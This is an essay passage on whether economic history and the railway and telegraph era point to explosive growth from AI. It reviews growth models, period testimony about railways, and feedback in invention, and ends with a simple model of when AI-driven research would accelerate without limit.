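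A study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, described in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), examined 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found that none of the common explanations for falling birth rates fits the whole pattern. Those explanations include contraception, city life, and more schooling and paid work for women, all cited by IBTimes UK. Recent falls have been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also conclude that humanity is now probably below replacement fertility, the number of births needed to keep the population constant in the long run. The population is still growing because earlier, larger generations are having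 their children now.

### Hanson's growth modes

Using similar data, Robin Hanson argued in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the world economy has grown exponentially for very long periods, each with its own doubling time, rather than along one accelerating curve, and that it has switched from one period to the next twice. For the oldest periods, he used population as a stand-in for output.

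| Growth mode | Approximate doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | About 280-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

Hanson estimates the next doubling time by dividing the industrial economy's, 15 years, by the speedup from an earlier transition. If a third transition sped growth up 60-fold, as the second did, the economy would double every three months. If it matched the first, the economy would double about every 20 days. In the 2000 paper he estimated industry's doubling time at only 6.3 years, which shortens the answer to about two weeks. His fitted curve was approaching that 6.3-year rate, but the world economy has never sustained it.

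Hanson also had a reason to think another transition might be near. In his fit, the economy grew a few hundredfold in each mode before the next one took over. World output is now more than two hundred times its level in 1700, so by this measure the industrial mode is about as far along as the earlier modes were when they ended. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The evidence is weak because two transitions are too few to establish how large the next would be or how long it would take to arrive. They do show that the growth rate of the whole economy can rise enormously, even after a long period of steady growth.

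Hanson found that industry took over more gradually than farming had, because farmers largely replaced hunters, while factories needed farms to feed their workers. In a 2008 article, he thought that even if a third transition were as gradual as the industrial one in proportion to its speed, the economy would go from its first noticeable acceleration to doubling every year in about three years.

### Roodman's random path

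David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the single accelerating curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his best fit, each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%, so growth was hyperbolic but accelerated less steeply than in von Foerster's formula.

Fitting a plain curve to history means treating every departure from it as measurement error. If the Black Death kills a third of Europe, the curve's later path doesn't change. Roodman instead let random shocks change the path itself. On the simplest hyperbola, an economy that starts at 2% growth a year doubles by year 25 and reaches infinity in year 50. If a war halves the economy in year 25, it returns to its starting size and reaches infinity in year 75. If a boom doubles it in year 25 instead, it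 reaches infinity twelve and a half years later.

Because Roodman's model includes randomness, it gives a range of possible doomsday dates, with 2047 in the middle, rather than a single date. Including randomness also lets researchers calculate how unlikely each observation was, given the data before it. Roodman found that growth was faster during the industrial revolution, and slower in recent decades, than the model would have predicted from earlier data.

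Recent growth has fallen far short of Roodman's curve. With his exponent, the number of years left before output becomes infinite is 1/(0.55 × the annual growth rate). For that to happen in 2047, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but it grew by around 3%. Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limited natural resources, and showed that adding them can turn the explosion into a collapse. But he took seriously the idea that growth is unstable, and that an economy whose growth feeds on itself need not settle down to the steady few per cent a year that most economists assume.

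### Garfinkel's doubts

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, questioned whether the long acceleration ever happened. Much of the evidence for it comes from periods without reliable counts of population or output. Modern estimates of world population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. If the population was 610 million in 1700, it grew by an average of 0.075% a year from the low estimate, or 0.025% from the high one. Estimates of ancient output are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence, which adds a second guess.

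Even if we accept the usual population estimates, they do not rise smoothly. In one widely used set, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, population grew from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, and then to only 265 million by 1000. Growth averaged 0.12% a year over the first thousand years and 0.04% over the next thousand, whereas on a hyperbolic curve it would have sped up. The shocks in Roodman's model can account for this, since plagues and collapsing empires were real, but a model that can fit a slowdown lasting a thousand years is very hard to refute.

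Garfinkel thought the record was at least as consistent with separate jumps as with a smooth curve. On this view, growth was slow and showed little trend throughout the farming era, then rose sharply in the last few centuries for reasons particular to that period. A smooth curve through both eras would treat growth with different causes as a single process.

Some evidence for the feedback does not depend on ancient totals. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) compared lands that rising seas cut off from each other about 12,000 years ago. If more people produce more ideas, the larger lands should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the connected mass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, while the few people on tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the theory's prediction, but there are only five cases, and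 Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Larger populations probably did help invention, but it is unproven that this made growth accelerate steadily for ten thousand years.

### Alexander and the year 1960

The writer Scott Alexander accepted that economic growth had accelerated, but argued in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that the acceleration stopped around 1960. The essay, which grew out of a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a feedback loop. More people make more discoveries, discoveries increase the food supply, and more food supports more people, so the economy's doubling time keeps shrinking. Alexander argued that it had shrunk for millennia, on a trend that would have reached zero some time this century. In his account, economies kept getting richer after 1960, but the added wealth no longer led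 to more people, and so no longer to proportionally more inventors.

This fits the history of population well, since population growth peaked in 1963, but it fits output less well. On Maddison's figures, the world economy grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 4.9% a year, and has averaged about 3% since then, so output left the curve more than a decade after Alexander's date. Some lag makes sense, because fewer births in 1965 would not have meant fewer inventors until the 1990s. But the slowdown of the 1970s came too early to be caused by a shortage of inventors. Oil prices and the end of postwar rebuilding are more likely causes of that slowdown.

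Alexander's explanation matters for AI because the loop is missing workers who can have ideas. If machines could do that job, money might again be able to buy such workers.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus thought that an approaching singularity should show up in ordinary statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised 2021), he asked whether ever cheaper computing could make growth accelerate without limit. The answer depends on how well computers can substitute for everything else, especially labour.

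Suppose output starts at 1, made with one unit of computing and one of labour, and computing then increases a hundredfold while labour stays the same. If computing is a poor substitute for labour, output might follow the formula 2/(1/C + 1/L), where C is computing and L is labour. Output then rises to 1.98 and can never exceed 2, because the fixed amount of labour limits it. If computing is a good substitute, output might follow (½√C + ½√L)². It then rises to about 30, and more computing always raises it further. In this second case, growth speeds up as computing accounts for more of the output, and eventually depends on computing alone.

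Nordhaus derived seven tests of whether the economy was in the second case. If it was, productivity growth should be rising, for example, and a growing share of income should be going to the owners of capital rather than to workers. Five of the seven tests came out negative. The two positive ones were capital's share of income and the share of computers and software within capital. Both shares were growing so slowly that he put any singularity at least about a century away.

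These tests are better than extending a curve, because each follows from a stated mechanism and could have come out differently. But they measure only how substitutable computers have been so far. Nordhaus's data came from an era when software did routine work and people did the rest, and a machine that can do research changes how substitutable computers are. A feedback loop confined to a few AI companies would also be too small at first to show up in any of his seven national figures.

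### Where 1840–1950 falls

Hanson treats the period as a transition between growth modes. World output doubled about every 75 years between 1820 and 1870 and about every 35 years from 1870 to 1950, and it did not reach a doubling time of 15 years until after 1950. The new mode therefore took well over a century to reach full speed, and nobody in 1870 could have inferred its final growth rate from the statistics. This precedent supports the possibility of another large rise in growth from AI, even if the first years look modest.

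Roodman and Alexander treat 1840–1950 as one stretch of a much longer acceleration. In their account, railways and telegraphs came from a world with more people and more ideas, and the industrial revolution needs no separate cause, although Roodman's fit suggests that growth in the period was unusually fast even for that trend. On this reading, AI would only have to restore a feedback that operated for most of history and lapsed within living memory.

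Platt and Bisson place the period on the steep part of an S-curve that has since flattened. World population now looks like an S-curve, but its largest yearly increases came in the late 1980s, long after 1950. This reading gives some reason to expect AI to be a late and smaller addition to a transformation that is nearly over. Its weakness is that a limit on the growth of one thing need not apply to another. Platt was right about passenger speeds but wrong about computers, and a limit on human population does not limit the number of machines.

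If Garfinkel is right, 1840–1950 belongs to a single jump with its own causes, and no general law of history implies that another will happen or rules one out. The case for explosive growth from AI would then have to rest on what AI can do. This is the most defensible of the four readings, because the data before 1700 are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate steps. The precedent argument can still rely on the jump itself, which is not in doubt. An economist in 1700 who expected world output to keep doubling every few centuries, as it had as far as anyone could tell, would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

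## What contemporaries felt, and whether every age feels it

Many people who saw the first railways and telegraphs were sure they were living through a turning point, though nobody in 1840 could have learned from statistics that world growth was speeding up. Their letters, essays and newspaper columns are the most direct evidence that the period was a sharp break in human life. This evidence is hard to weigh because people in other centuries have felt much the same.

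### Witnesses to the railway

The actress Fanny Kemble rode on the new railway between Manchester and Liverpool in 1830. She wrote that an ordinary sheet of paper was enough for love, but a railway and her "ecstasies" needed a bigger one. Stevenson's *Reading Between the Lines* also quotes her account of standing up with her bonnet off to drink in the air. Both passages describe her delight in the ride rather than a sense that a new age had begun.

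Heinrich Heine, a German poet who reported on Paris for German newspapers while in exile there, made the larger claim. He wrote about the railway on 5 May 1843, just as lines opened from Paris to Rouen and Orléans. In his letter, which Maison de Balzac's *The Railroad* reprints in English translation, Heine said that a new era in universal history was beginning and that his generation could boast of having been there. In another part of the letter, which the German historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch quotes in *Railroad Space and Railroad Time*, Heine compared the railway with gunpowder and printing, and felt the "tremendous foreboding" that comes with an event whose consequences nobody can calculate.

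Heine also joked in the letter that the railway had killed space and left only time, and that he wished he had enough money to kill time properly too. The trip to Orléans, about 75 miles, took three and a half hours, or a little over 20 miles per hour. (Schivelbusch's English version has four and a half, probably because a translator misread *vierthalb*, an old German word for three and a half.) Heine's most famous passage, in which he smells German linden trees and hears the North Sea breaking at his door, imagines what would happen once the railways reached Belgium and Germany. It is evidence of what he expected more than of how his life had changed.

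Other people had more immediate worries. Maison de Balzac reports fears that the speed would suffocate passengers and that temperature changes in tunnels would ruin their lungs. In July 1843, two months after Heine's letter, the caricaturist Honoré Daumier drew passengers on a pleasure trip to Orléans, sitting soaked in an open carriage.

In 1860 the English novelist William Makepeace Thackeray wrote in *De Juventute*, an essay for the *Cornhill Magazine*, that the railway had started a new era and that people of his age belonged to both the old one and the new. He compared those who had lived before railways to Noah's family stepping out of the ark, and to old zoo animals who talk at night about the world before the flood. He had once known a man who invented a flying machine but could not raise the £500 to build it. Thackeray thought somebody else would have to build one, but that it would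 only be a further step on a journey that had already begun.

Writing 43 years before the Wright brothers flew, Thackeray already put the great break in the past, in an essay whose title means "On Youth". Although a man of 49 might mourn the world of his childhood in any century, Thackeray named a dividing line that other people could check, since no Briton of his age had grown up with passenger trains. His symbol of the new age was less apt, because the ship he imagined his generation boarding, with "Brunel's vast deck", was the *Great Eastern*, a giant that lost its owners a fortune.

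In 1880, when trains and telegrams were already ordinary, Friedrich Nietzsche remarked that nobody had dared to draw the "thousand-year conclusion" of the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph. The remark comes from *The Wanderer and His Shadow*, which later became part of *Human, All-Too-Human*. Nietzsche was saying that the most important consequences of these inventions were still unknown, whereas Heine had reported a shock. Nietzsche's claim is about a prediction horizon, and someone could make it long after the excitement had worn off.

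### The telegraph and the American Union

American newspaper editors made a more definite prediction, that the telegraph would hold the country together, and the Civil War soon tested it. When Morse's line opened in May 1844, an editor at the *New York Herald* wanted wires to join the country's main cities "in one magnetic embrace" and create an unbreakable bond. Reason quotes similar hopes from the *Baltimore Patriot* and from *The Loco-Foco*, a radical paper in Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh editor wrote that the telegraph would do more to prevent disunion than the wisest government could. He thought it removed all doubt that a republic could rule a continent, and that American expansion was now as natural and safe as New York City's growth to the Harlem River.

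Some Americans expected still more. Another *Herald* article, reprinted in *Newspaper Accounts Regarding the Telegraph*, ranked the telegraph with printing and steam, and predicted that the movement they had begun would far surpass that of Moses and the prophets. Spiritualists held séances with electric batteries and telegraph machines, and called the practice "spiritual telegraphy". Talking to the dead may have seemed less absurd to people who knew a message could cross forty miles in a second.

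Seventeen years after Morse's demonstration, eleven states had left the Union, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The telegraph line to California opened in October 1861, six months after the fighting began.

The editors had assumed that Americans were divided because they were far apart, but the quarrel over slavery grew worse with closer contact. Reason argues that when Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, Southerners expected Republican officials to take over their post offices and let in abolitionist literature, with railways, steamships and telegraphs helping to spread the message. This shows that people can correctly see that a technology is important and still get the direction of its effects wrong, though not that the telegraph caused the war, since the quarrel was much older.

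People had hoped for the same thing before. After the War of 1812, as Comegna recounts, the young congressman John C. Calhoun feared disunion above all and urged his colleagues to bind the republic together with roads. He later became the South's leading defender of slavery and of a state's right to reject federal laws. In Britain, the politician Lord John Russell told a dinner in Liverpool in 1838 that the "annihilation of time and space" would help to harmonise all interests. *The Annihilation of Space* (Litvine 2021) traces a similar hope to the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, who expected travel and trade to make nations disappear. Because people attached this hope to roads, railways and telegraphs in turn, we can learn little from it about what was special about any of them.

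### Three historians of speed

Schivelbusch wanted to explain why so many people described faster travel as the destruction of space. Early English trains averaged 20 to 30 miles per hour, about three times as fast as a coach, so a journey took a third of the time. A writer in the *Quarterly Review* in 1839 imagined the whole population moving its chairs two-thirds of the way towards the fireside of the capital. The French economist Constantin Pecqueur similarly redrew the map of France, putting Lille at Louvres, a small town just outside Paris. That is about a ninth of Lille's real distance from Paris, so he was either counting on much faster trains or exaggerating.

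Schivelbusch thought that rail travellers had lost something real, the country between the two ends of the trip, because they no longer passed through every village on the road as coach passengers had. But the shock faded within a generation. In the winter of 1874–75 the poet Stéphane Mallarmé described rich Parisians travelling calmly to the Mediterranean, paying no attention to the landscape. He also called Normandy, like Brittany, part of the Western Railway.

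In *The Culture of Time and Space, 1880–1918*, the American historian Stephen Kern found another such shock in the years of the telephone, wireless, cinema and car. He traced how faster transport and communication shrank what he called "lived distance". He also argued that telegrams and telephone calls overwhelmed the diplomats of July 1914, who had learned their trade at a slower pace. If Schivelbusch and Kern are both right, people got used to the train and then were disoriented again by the telephone.

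The German historian Reinhart Koselleck thought the feeling that history was speeding up became widespread only after the French and industrial revolutions. Before then, most people could expect their children's lives to resemble their own, so experience was a good guide to the future. Afterwards, people increasingly expected the future to differ from what they had experienced.

Koselleck knew that the idea of shrinking time was much older. In the Tiburtine Sibyl, an ancient prophecy, years shrink to months, months to weeks, and weeks to days before the end of the world. In 1886 the engineer and industrialist Werner von Siemens also spoke of a law of acceleration. The two ideas are strikingly similar, but the prophecy was about something God would do, while Siemens thought he was describing something engineers had already done, so only his claim could be checked against a timetable.

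Litvine, a historian at Cambridge, rejects much of this literature, partly because of the history of the phrase itself. In 1727 the poet Alexander Pope published a mock guide to writing bad poetry, in which one example of ridiculous exaggeration was a lover's plea to the gods to "annihilate but space and time". Americans later applied the words to steamboats, and by the late 1830s British politicians were using them seriously. So when a newspaper editor wrote that the telegraph had annihilated space, he was repeating a cliché, and we can't infer much about what he felt.

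Litvine also searched three databases of British newspapers and periodicals. The number of articles about railways rose almost twentyfold between 1820–39 and 1840–59, but few of them were about space. Early articles were mostly about whether the railways were a sound investment, and accidents were the most common subject throughout the century. Landowners who complained about ruined countryside were usually worried about the value of their property. The Duke of Wellington, a famous opponent of railways, later made a lot of money from railway shares.

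This is good evidence that Heine and the poets were untypical of what people read. It is weaker evidence about what people felt, because newspapers report events such as crashes, and a gradual change in people's sense of distance is not an event in the same way. It is harder to answer Litvine's more general point that we cannot infer from a chart of travel times that people experienced a smaller world, or work out from a poem about a smaller world how fast the trains were.

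### Whose testimony is missing

Nearly all the famous witnesses were educated city people who wrote for a living. Litvine points out that people used the railway differently depending on their sex, their class and whether they lived in town or country. In Belgium, cheap workers' tickets let labourers stay in their villages and commute to industrial towns. By 1900 more than a fifth of Belgian workers travelled by train. For them, the railway partly prevented a rupture, because without it many would have had to move.

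Few labourers left an opinion on whether they were living through a new era, but novelists sometimes imagined one for them. *Singularities in the rearview mirror* (Sutherland, 2014) quotes the writer Jo Walton, who described George Eliot as someone who had lived through a singularity. In Eliot's *Middlemarch*, set around 1830, farm workers with hayforks chase off some railway surveyors. An old labourer, Timothy Cooper, says he has seen canals, war and peace come and go, and none of it made any difference to the poor. He expects the railway to leave them further behind. Cooper is fictional, and Eliot wrote him forty years after the events, but he makes an argument that Heine and Thackeray never considered, that a change can transform a country and still seem to the poor like more of the same.

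Other people did not feel distance shrink until about a century after Heine did. Sutherland's readers mention parts of Appalachia that had bad roads or none until the 1950s. One reader from the coast of Maine had great-grandparents who in the 1930s still went by wagon once a year to Bangor, forty miles away, to buy what they could not make or find nearby.

The largest gap concerns people under colonial rule. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that a civilised man had a wider sense of ownership than a "savage", and one of his examples was a man who held bonds in an Indian railway. Spencer took the investor's point of view, not that of the Indians who lived beside the track. Some Indians did write about the railways. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), Mohandas Gandhi argued that they had tightened Britain's hold on India, spread plague and made famines more frequent, because farmers sold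 their grain wherever it fetched the highest price. Gandhi had trained as a lawyer in London, though, so he was not a typical villager. One of Sutherland's readers suggests novels such as Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, about an Igbo community before and after the British arrive. The evidence of rupture is much stronger for people whose own governments and courts disappeared within a few years than for Parisians who could reach Orléans faster. But conquest caused that rupture, and steamships and telegraphs only made the conquest easier.

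### Why the turning point always seems near

People were alarmed by speed before the railway. When John Campbell, a future Lord Chancellor, was young, people warned him against mail coaches that went at eight miles per hour. They told him that passengers had died of apoplexy from the rapid motion after arriving in London from Edinburgh. Trains at thirty miles per hour apparently inspired much the same fear. If people react this way to any change from what they are used to, their feelings are a poor measure of how large the change is, and every generation might believe it is living through the turning point.

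Kevin Kelly made the mathematical version of this argument in The Technium. He was responding to Kurzweil, who writes in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* that progress is starting to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend first becomes noticeable. Kelly points out that an exponential curve has no knee, since it seems to shoot upwards wherever the chart ends. He also describes a chart of Kurzweil's in which the gaps between great events shrink towards the present. The chart stopped about thirty years before Kelly wrote, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening right then.

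Kelly went further and argued that people cannot perceive such a transition while they are in it. In his example, a cave dweller at a fire announces that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. This is plausible for language, which probably developed over many thousands of years, but wrong for the railway. Heine announced a new era in the week the lines opened, and Thackeray could say which side of the divide he was born on. Kelly expects faster change to hide the deeper change in the rules of life, so he could reply that they noticed only the speed. But if he dismisses their accounts on those grounds, no testimony could count against his claim.

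The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers a different explanation, based on memory. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he lists breakthroughs in computing, each of which took about half as long to arrive as the one before. He then undermines the list by imagining a historian in 1525 who finds the same pattern.

| | Schmidhuber's history of computing | The historian of 1525 |
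|---|---|---|
| First event | Mechanical calculator, 1623 | Printing in Europe, about 1444 |
| Second event | Babbage's programmable computer design, 1834–40 | Columbus reaches America, 1492 |
| Third event | Theory of computation and the first working computers, 1931–41 | The Reformation, about 1516 |
| Fourth event | World Wide Web, 1990 | – |
| Next event due | 2015 | 1528 |
| Gaps shrink to zero | 2030–2040 | 1540 |

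The historian's first gap is 48 years and the second is 24. If the gaps kept halving, to 12, 6, 3 and so on, their total would approach 96 years. Counting from 1444, that leads to 1540, a year when nothing special happened to history.

Schmidhuber suspects that the way people remember the past makes history seem to speed up towards the present. Suppose a history book gives one chapter to the last hundred years, one to the hundred years before that, one to the two hundred before that, and one to the four hundred before that. The chapters begin 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, so the gaps between them shrink as they near the present. A book written to the same plan in 1525 would have shown the same apparent acceleration towards 1525.

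Schmidhuber also applied the halving rule to all of human history, starting about 41,000 years before 2040 and allowing an error of about 10% in each date. If we move the end of the series from 2040 back to 2006, when he wrote, every date shifts by 34 years, which is within that margin for anything before 1700. So most of his list fits a convergence on his own present just as well as one on 2040. Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963 and hoped to see the great event, warned that this might lead him to notice the patterns he wanted.

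Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the future of people and machines, explained the same impression by what people choose to measure. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, he recalled that forecasters had first been excited about population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Growth in population and then in energy use slowed down, and each time attention moved on. It left space for computers before expansion there had even had time to slow. He thought people naturally watch whatever is about to peak, because it is the most impressive trend of the moment, and then see all of history as a preparation for it. Extending a trend without understanding its cause was only an exercise, he wrote. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. (A boy four feet tall would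 need about ten years.)

We should expect this pattern because an S-curve adds the most per year at its midpoint, so someone who looks for the largest yearly gains will tend to find a trend just before its gains start to shrink. Von Foerster published his population formula three years before population growth peaked, and Platt wrote about the rise in travel speed when airliners had nearly stopped getting faster. Chislenko's rule explains why many exciting trends disappoint, but it doesn't predict which ones will. He also expected people to lose interest in computing power soon, but almost three decades later it is still growing, and more people than ever are watching it.

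### Altman's smooth curve

Sam Altman describes the same effect in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. Kelly had concluded that the singularity is a mirage, but Altman concludes that it is real and will feel manageable. He asks readers to compare how a forecast of 2025's AI would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like. He says people are first amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel.

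Schivelbusch's account of Parisians supports him on this point. They took about thirty years to go from Heine's foreboding to ignoring the view from the train, and people today seem to get used to new AI systems much faster. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was looking beyond superintelligent AI to what might come next, for the first time in more than a decade.

However, the essay does not consistently describe a smooth exponential, in which the growth rate never changes. Altman also writes that if AI lets researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in one month, the rate of progress will obviously be quite different. He is right. If research became ten times faster, the growth rate would rise at a particular date, and people living then would have a better reason than perspective to think their time was special.

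The other weakness is the step from "people will adapt" to "this will go well". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be. Altman does list serious problems, including how to make AI systems act on what people really want. But getting used to something is not evidence that it is safe. Europeans in 1913 were used to railways and mostly thought of them as dangerous only when a train crashed, yet a year later those railways were carrying millions of men to the front.

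### Checking the feeling against fixed measures

Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 felt that history was accelerating, but news travelled hardly any faster in his time than in Roman Egypt, so by that measure nothing had accelerated for well over a thousand years. A London newspaper reader who felt the same way in 1891 might have had the same bias of memory, but he could have pointed out that news from Asia, which had taken 153 days to arrive in 1819, now took one.

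The jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought also passes this test. It is just as large whether we look from 1945 or from today, and it would look the same to someone who had never heard of a singularity. Memory bias also doesn't explain the sudden run of mathematical problems solved with AI in 2026, because the count doesn't depend on how vividly anyone remembers earlier proofs.

Chislenko's warning still applies to the choice of measures. News and explosives come up in this argument because they changed so much, and someone who picked measures before looking at the results would find a milder break. Income per head is a fairer choice because economists use it for every period. Its growth in Britain rose from about 0.3% to 1.3% a year after 1820, which is still a break, but a much less dramatic one than the telegraph suggests. The jumps in news and explosives are real, but they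 don't show that everything else jumped too.

Kelly's mathematics also applies only to exponential curves, and one reader of the essay in The Technium objected that models of a singularity usually assume faster growth. On a hyperbolic curve, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the present does look different from the past. Someone who measured that rate could work out where they were on the curve and tell when a trend had begun to leave it, as world population did in the 1960s.

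Even on a plain exponential, some dates matter more than others if we compare the curve with something of fixed size. Bruce Cohen, a reader of Patrick Nielsen Hayden's blog, suggested the length of a human life. He argued that people can only ever predict so far ahead, and that at some point in the last three centuries this distance became shorter than a lifetime, so people lived to see how badly their education had prepared them for old age. The speed of news roughly illustrates the difference. At the average growth rate between Roman times and 1798, about 0.02% a year, news would have sped up by less than 2% over an eighty-year life, too little for anyone to notice. Someone born in 1819 who lived to 72 saw its speed rise more than 200-fold.

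This is the best defence of Thackeray. His sense of belonging to two worlds may have owed something to middle age, but the second world really was different from the first, by a measure that would have barely changed in any earlier lifetime. The viewpoint argument explains why people in so many periods have placed the climax of history in their own time, and why lists of milestones tend to converge on a date within a few decades of when they were written. It is a good reason to ignore such lists and to discount the feeling that something enormous is about to happen. But it doesn't apply to a measured break, or to an argument about what a particular machine can do.

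Altman's view of the past also requires that someone is still there to look back. One of Sutherland's readers, who posted as Daniel Boone, distinguished between soft singularities, which people can later look back on, and hard ones, which leave nobody recognisably human to do so. Every calm memory of a past upheaval comes from people who survived it, or from their descendants. These memories are good evidence that people can get used to trains and telephones, but people would have the same memories even if they could not survive some future change.

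## Feedback into invention: the nineteenth century and AI compared

The test for runaway feedback is whether inventions helped produce further inventions, and people's feelings about the pace of change can't show whether they did. Between 1840 and 1950, inventions did this in several ways. None of these feedback loops ran away, because people still had to do the inventing, some of which AI now does.

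### Railways that built railways

Railways used coal and iron and also carried them. A new line made it cheaper to bring coal and ore to an ironworks, which made rails cheaper, and therefore the next line cheaper to build. The economic historian Brian Mitchell estimated that British railways used about 18% of the country's pig iron between 1844 and 1851, so this feedback mattered to the iron industry.

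An example with invented figures shows why the feedback between railways and iron did not run away. Suppose freight makes up 20% of the cost of iron, and iron makes up 20% of the cost of a railway. If the first railway halves freight charges, iron becomes 10% cheaper and the next railway 2% cheaper. If that railway's owners pass on the whole saving, freight charges fall by another 2%, which cuts the cost of iron by 0.4% and of railways by 0.08%. Each round brings only 4% of the previous gain. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction, each improvement triggers 0.04 further improvements, but it would have to trigger more than one for the process to run away. Even if both shares were 50%, the figure would be only 0.25.

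The telegraph and the railway also helped each other. Railway companies let telegraph companies put up poles beside their tracks, and the telegraph let the railways run more trains. Most American lines had a single track, so when a train was late, the one coming the other way had to wait for it in a siding. From 1851, managers on the Erie Railroad could respond to a delay by telegraphing new orders to send the waiting train ahead. The company got more use out of the same track, but this was a one-time gain.

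Machine tools came closer to improving themselves, because toolmakers used lathes and planing machines to build better ones. Joseph Whitworth, a Manchester toolmaker, said in the 1850s that flattening a square foot of cast iron by hand had once cost 12 shillings, and that a planing machine now did it for less than a penny. That is a fall of more than 140-fold. But planing machines, like cheap rails, only made it cheaper to build what people had already designed.

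### Journals, laboratories and patents

Trains and steamships helped inventors by carrying journals and letters to people who could use them, but the effect on science as a whole is hard to find. The historian Derek de Solla Price estimated that about 100 scientific journals had been founded by 1800, 1,000 by 1850 and 10,000 by 1900. The total grew tenfold in each half-century, so the railway and the telegraph did not visibly change the pace.

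Better transport also gave inventors more customers. The economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff found that Americans in the early nineteenth century took out more patents once their county gained access to a canal or navigable river. Later, companies spent some of their profits on research. Around 1911 the telephone company AT&T began hiring physicists to find a way to amplify voices on long-distance lines. They improved the vacuum tube, which made the New York to San Francisco line of 1915 possible. The company went on to found Bell Telephone Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947.

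If these loops had been running away, the growth rate of invention should have kept rising. Instead, growth in the number of patents the United States granted each year slowed.

| Year | Patents granted | Per million people | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 460 | 27 | – |
| 1870 | 12,100 | 310 | 11.5% |
| 1890 | 25,300 | 400 | 3.7% |
| 1910 | 35,100 | 380 | 1.7% |
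| 1930 | 45,200 | 370 | 1.3% |
| 1950 | 43,000 | 280 | −0.2% |

Patents are a crude measure of invention, since one may cover the telephone and another a minor change to a can opener. Examiners also grew more lenient in the 1850s, which caused part of the surge before 1870. Still, a 26-fold rise in thirty years is too large for this alone to explain, and it suggests that the early feedback loops were strong. The loops then weakened, and patents per head showed no lasting rise after 1890, although inventors had telephones, electric light and far better laboratories.

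They also had many more colleagues. Surveys by the National Research Council counted about 2,800 scientists and engineers in American manufacturers' laboratories in 1921 and about 46,000 in 1946. Yet the country granted only 16% more patents in 1950 than in 1920. Some of the new researchers must have replaced independent inventors, so total research effort grew less than the surveys suggest, but it probably still grew much faster than patents. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern over a longer period. It estimated that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed.

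### Why people were the limit

A train could take an engineer to a meeting in a day instead of a week, but it could not make the engineer think faster. Cheaper iron could not shorten the twenty years of upbringing and schooling needed to produce another engineer.

The philosopher Toby Ord's study of feedback in AI research, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones in which new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If each further 1% gain is twice as hard once technology has doubled, a fixed number of researchers add the same absolute amount every year. If they take technology from 1 to 2 in the first decade, they take it to 3 in the next and 4 in the one after, so growth slows from 100% to 50% to 33% a decade. Technology keeps improving, but its growth is slower than exponential.

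In practice it grew faster than that because the number of researchers also rose, as populations grew, schooling expanded and more companies set up laboratories. But doubling a society's wealth did not automatically double its number of researchers.

### The condition for an intelligence explosion

An AI system that does research changes this, because better technology then supplies more researchers directly. Suppose a company uses all of its fixed supply of chips to run AI researchers. If the researchers find a way to make themselves twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers.

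Whether that sets off an intelligence explosion depends on two numbers. Let u be the factor by which research output rises when the number of researchers doubles. It is usually below 2, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Let d be the factor by which further progress gets harder when efficiency doubles. The pace of improvement changes by a factor of u/d each time efficiency doubles. If u is larger than d, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth is hyperbolic. If u is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

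Suppose u is 1.8, meaning that twice as many researchers produce 80% more research, and the first doubling takes a year. Then u/d is above the threshold if d is 1.5 (u/d = 1.2) and below it if d is 2.25 (u/d = 0.8).

| Doubling | Time it takes if d = 1.5 | Total so far | Time it takes if d = 2.25 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 1 year | 12 months | 1 year |
| 2nd | 10 months | 1.8 years | 15 months | 2.3 years |
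| 3rd | 8.3 months | 2.5 years | 19 months | 3.8 years |
| 5th | 5.8 months | 3.6 years | 29 months | 8.2 years |
| 10th | 2.3 months | 5.0 years | 89 months | 33 years |

In the case above the threshold, efficiency doubles infinitely many times within six years. In the case below it, efficiency also grows without limit, but the tenth doubling alone takes more than seven years. The two cases are hard to tell apart for the first two years.

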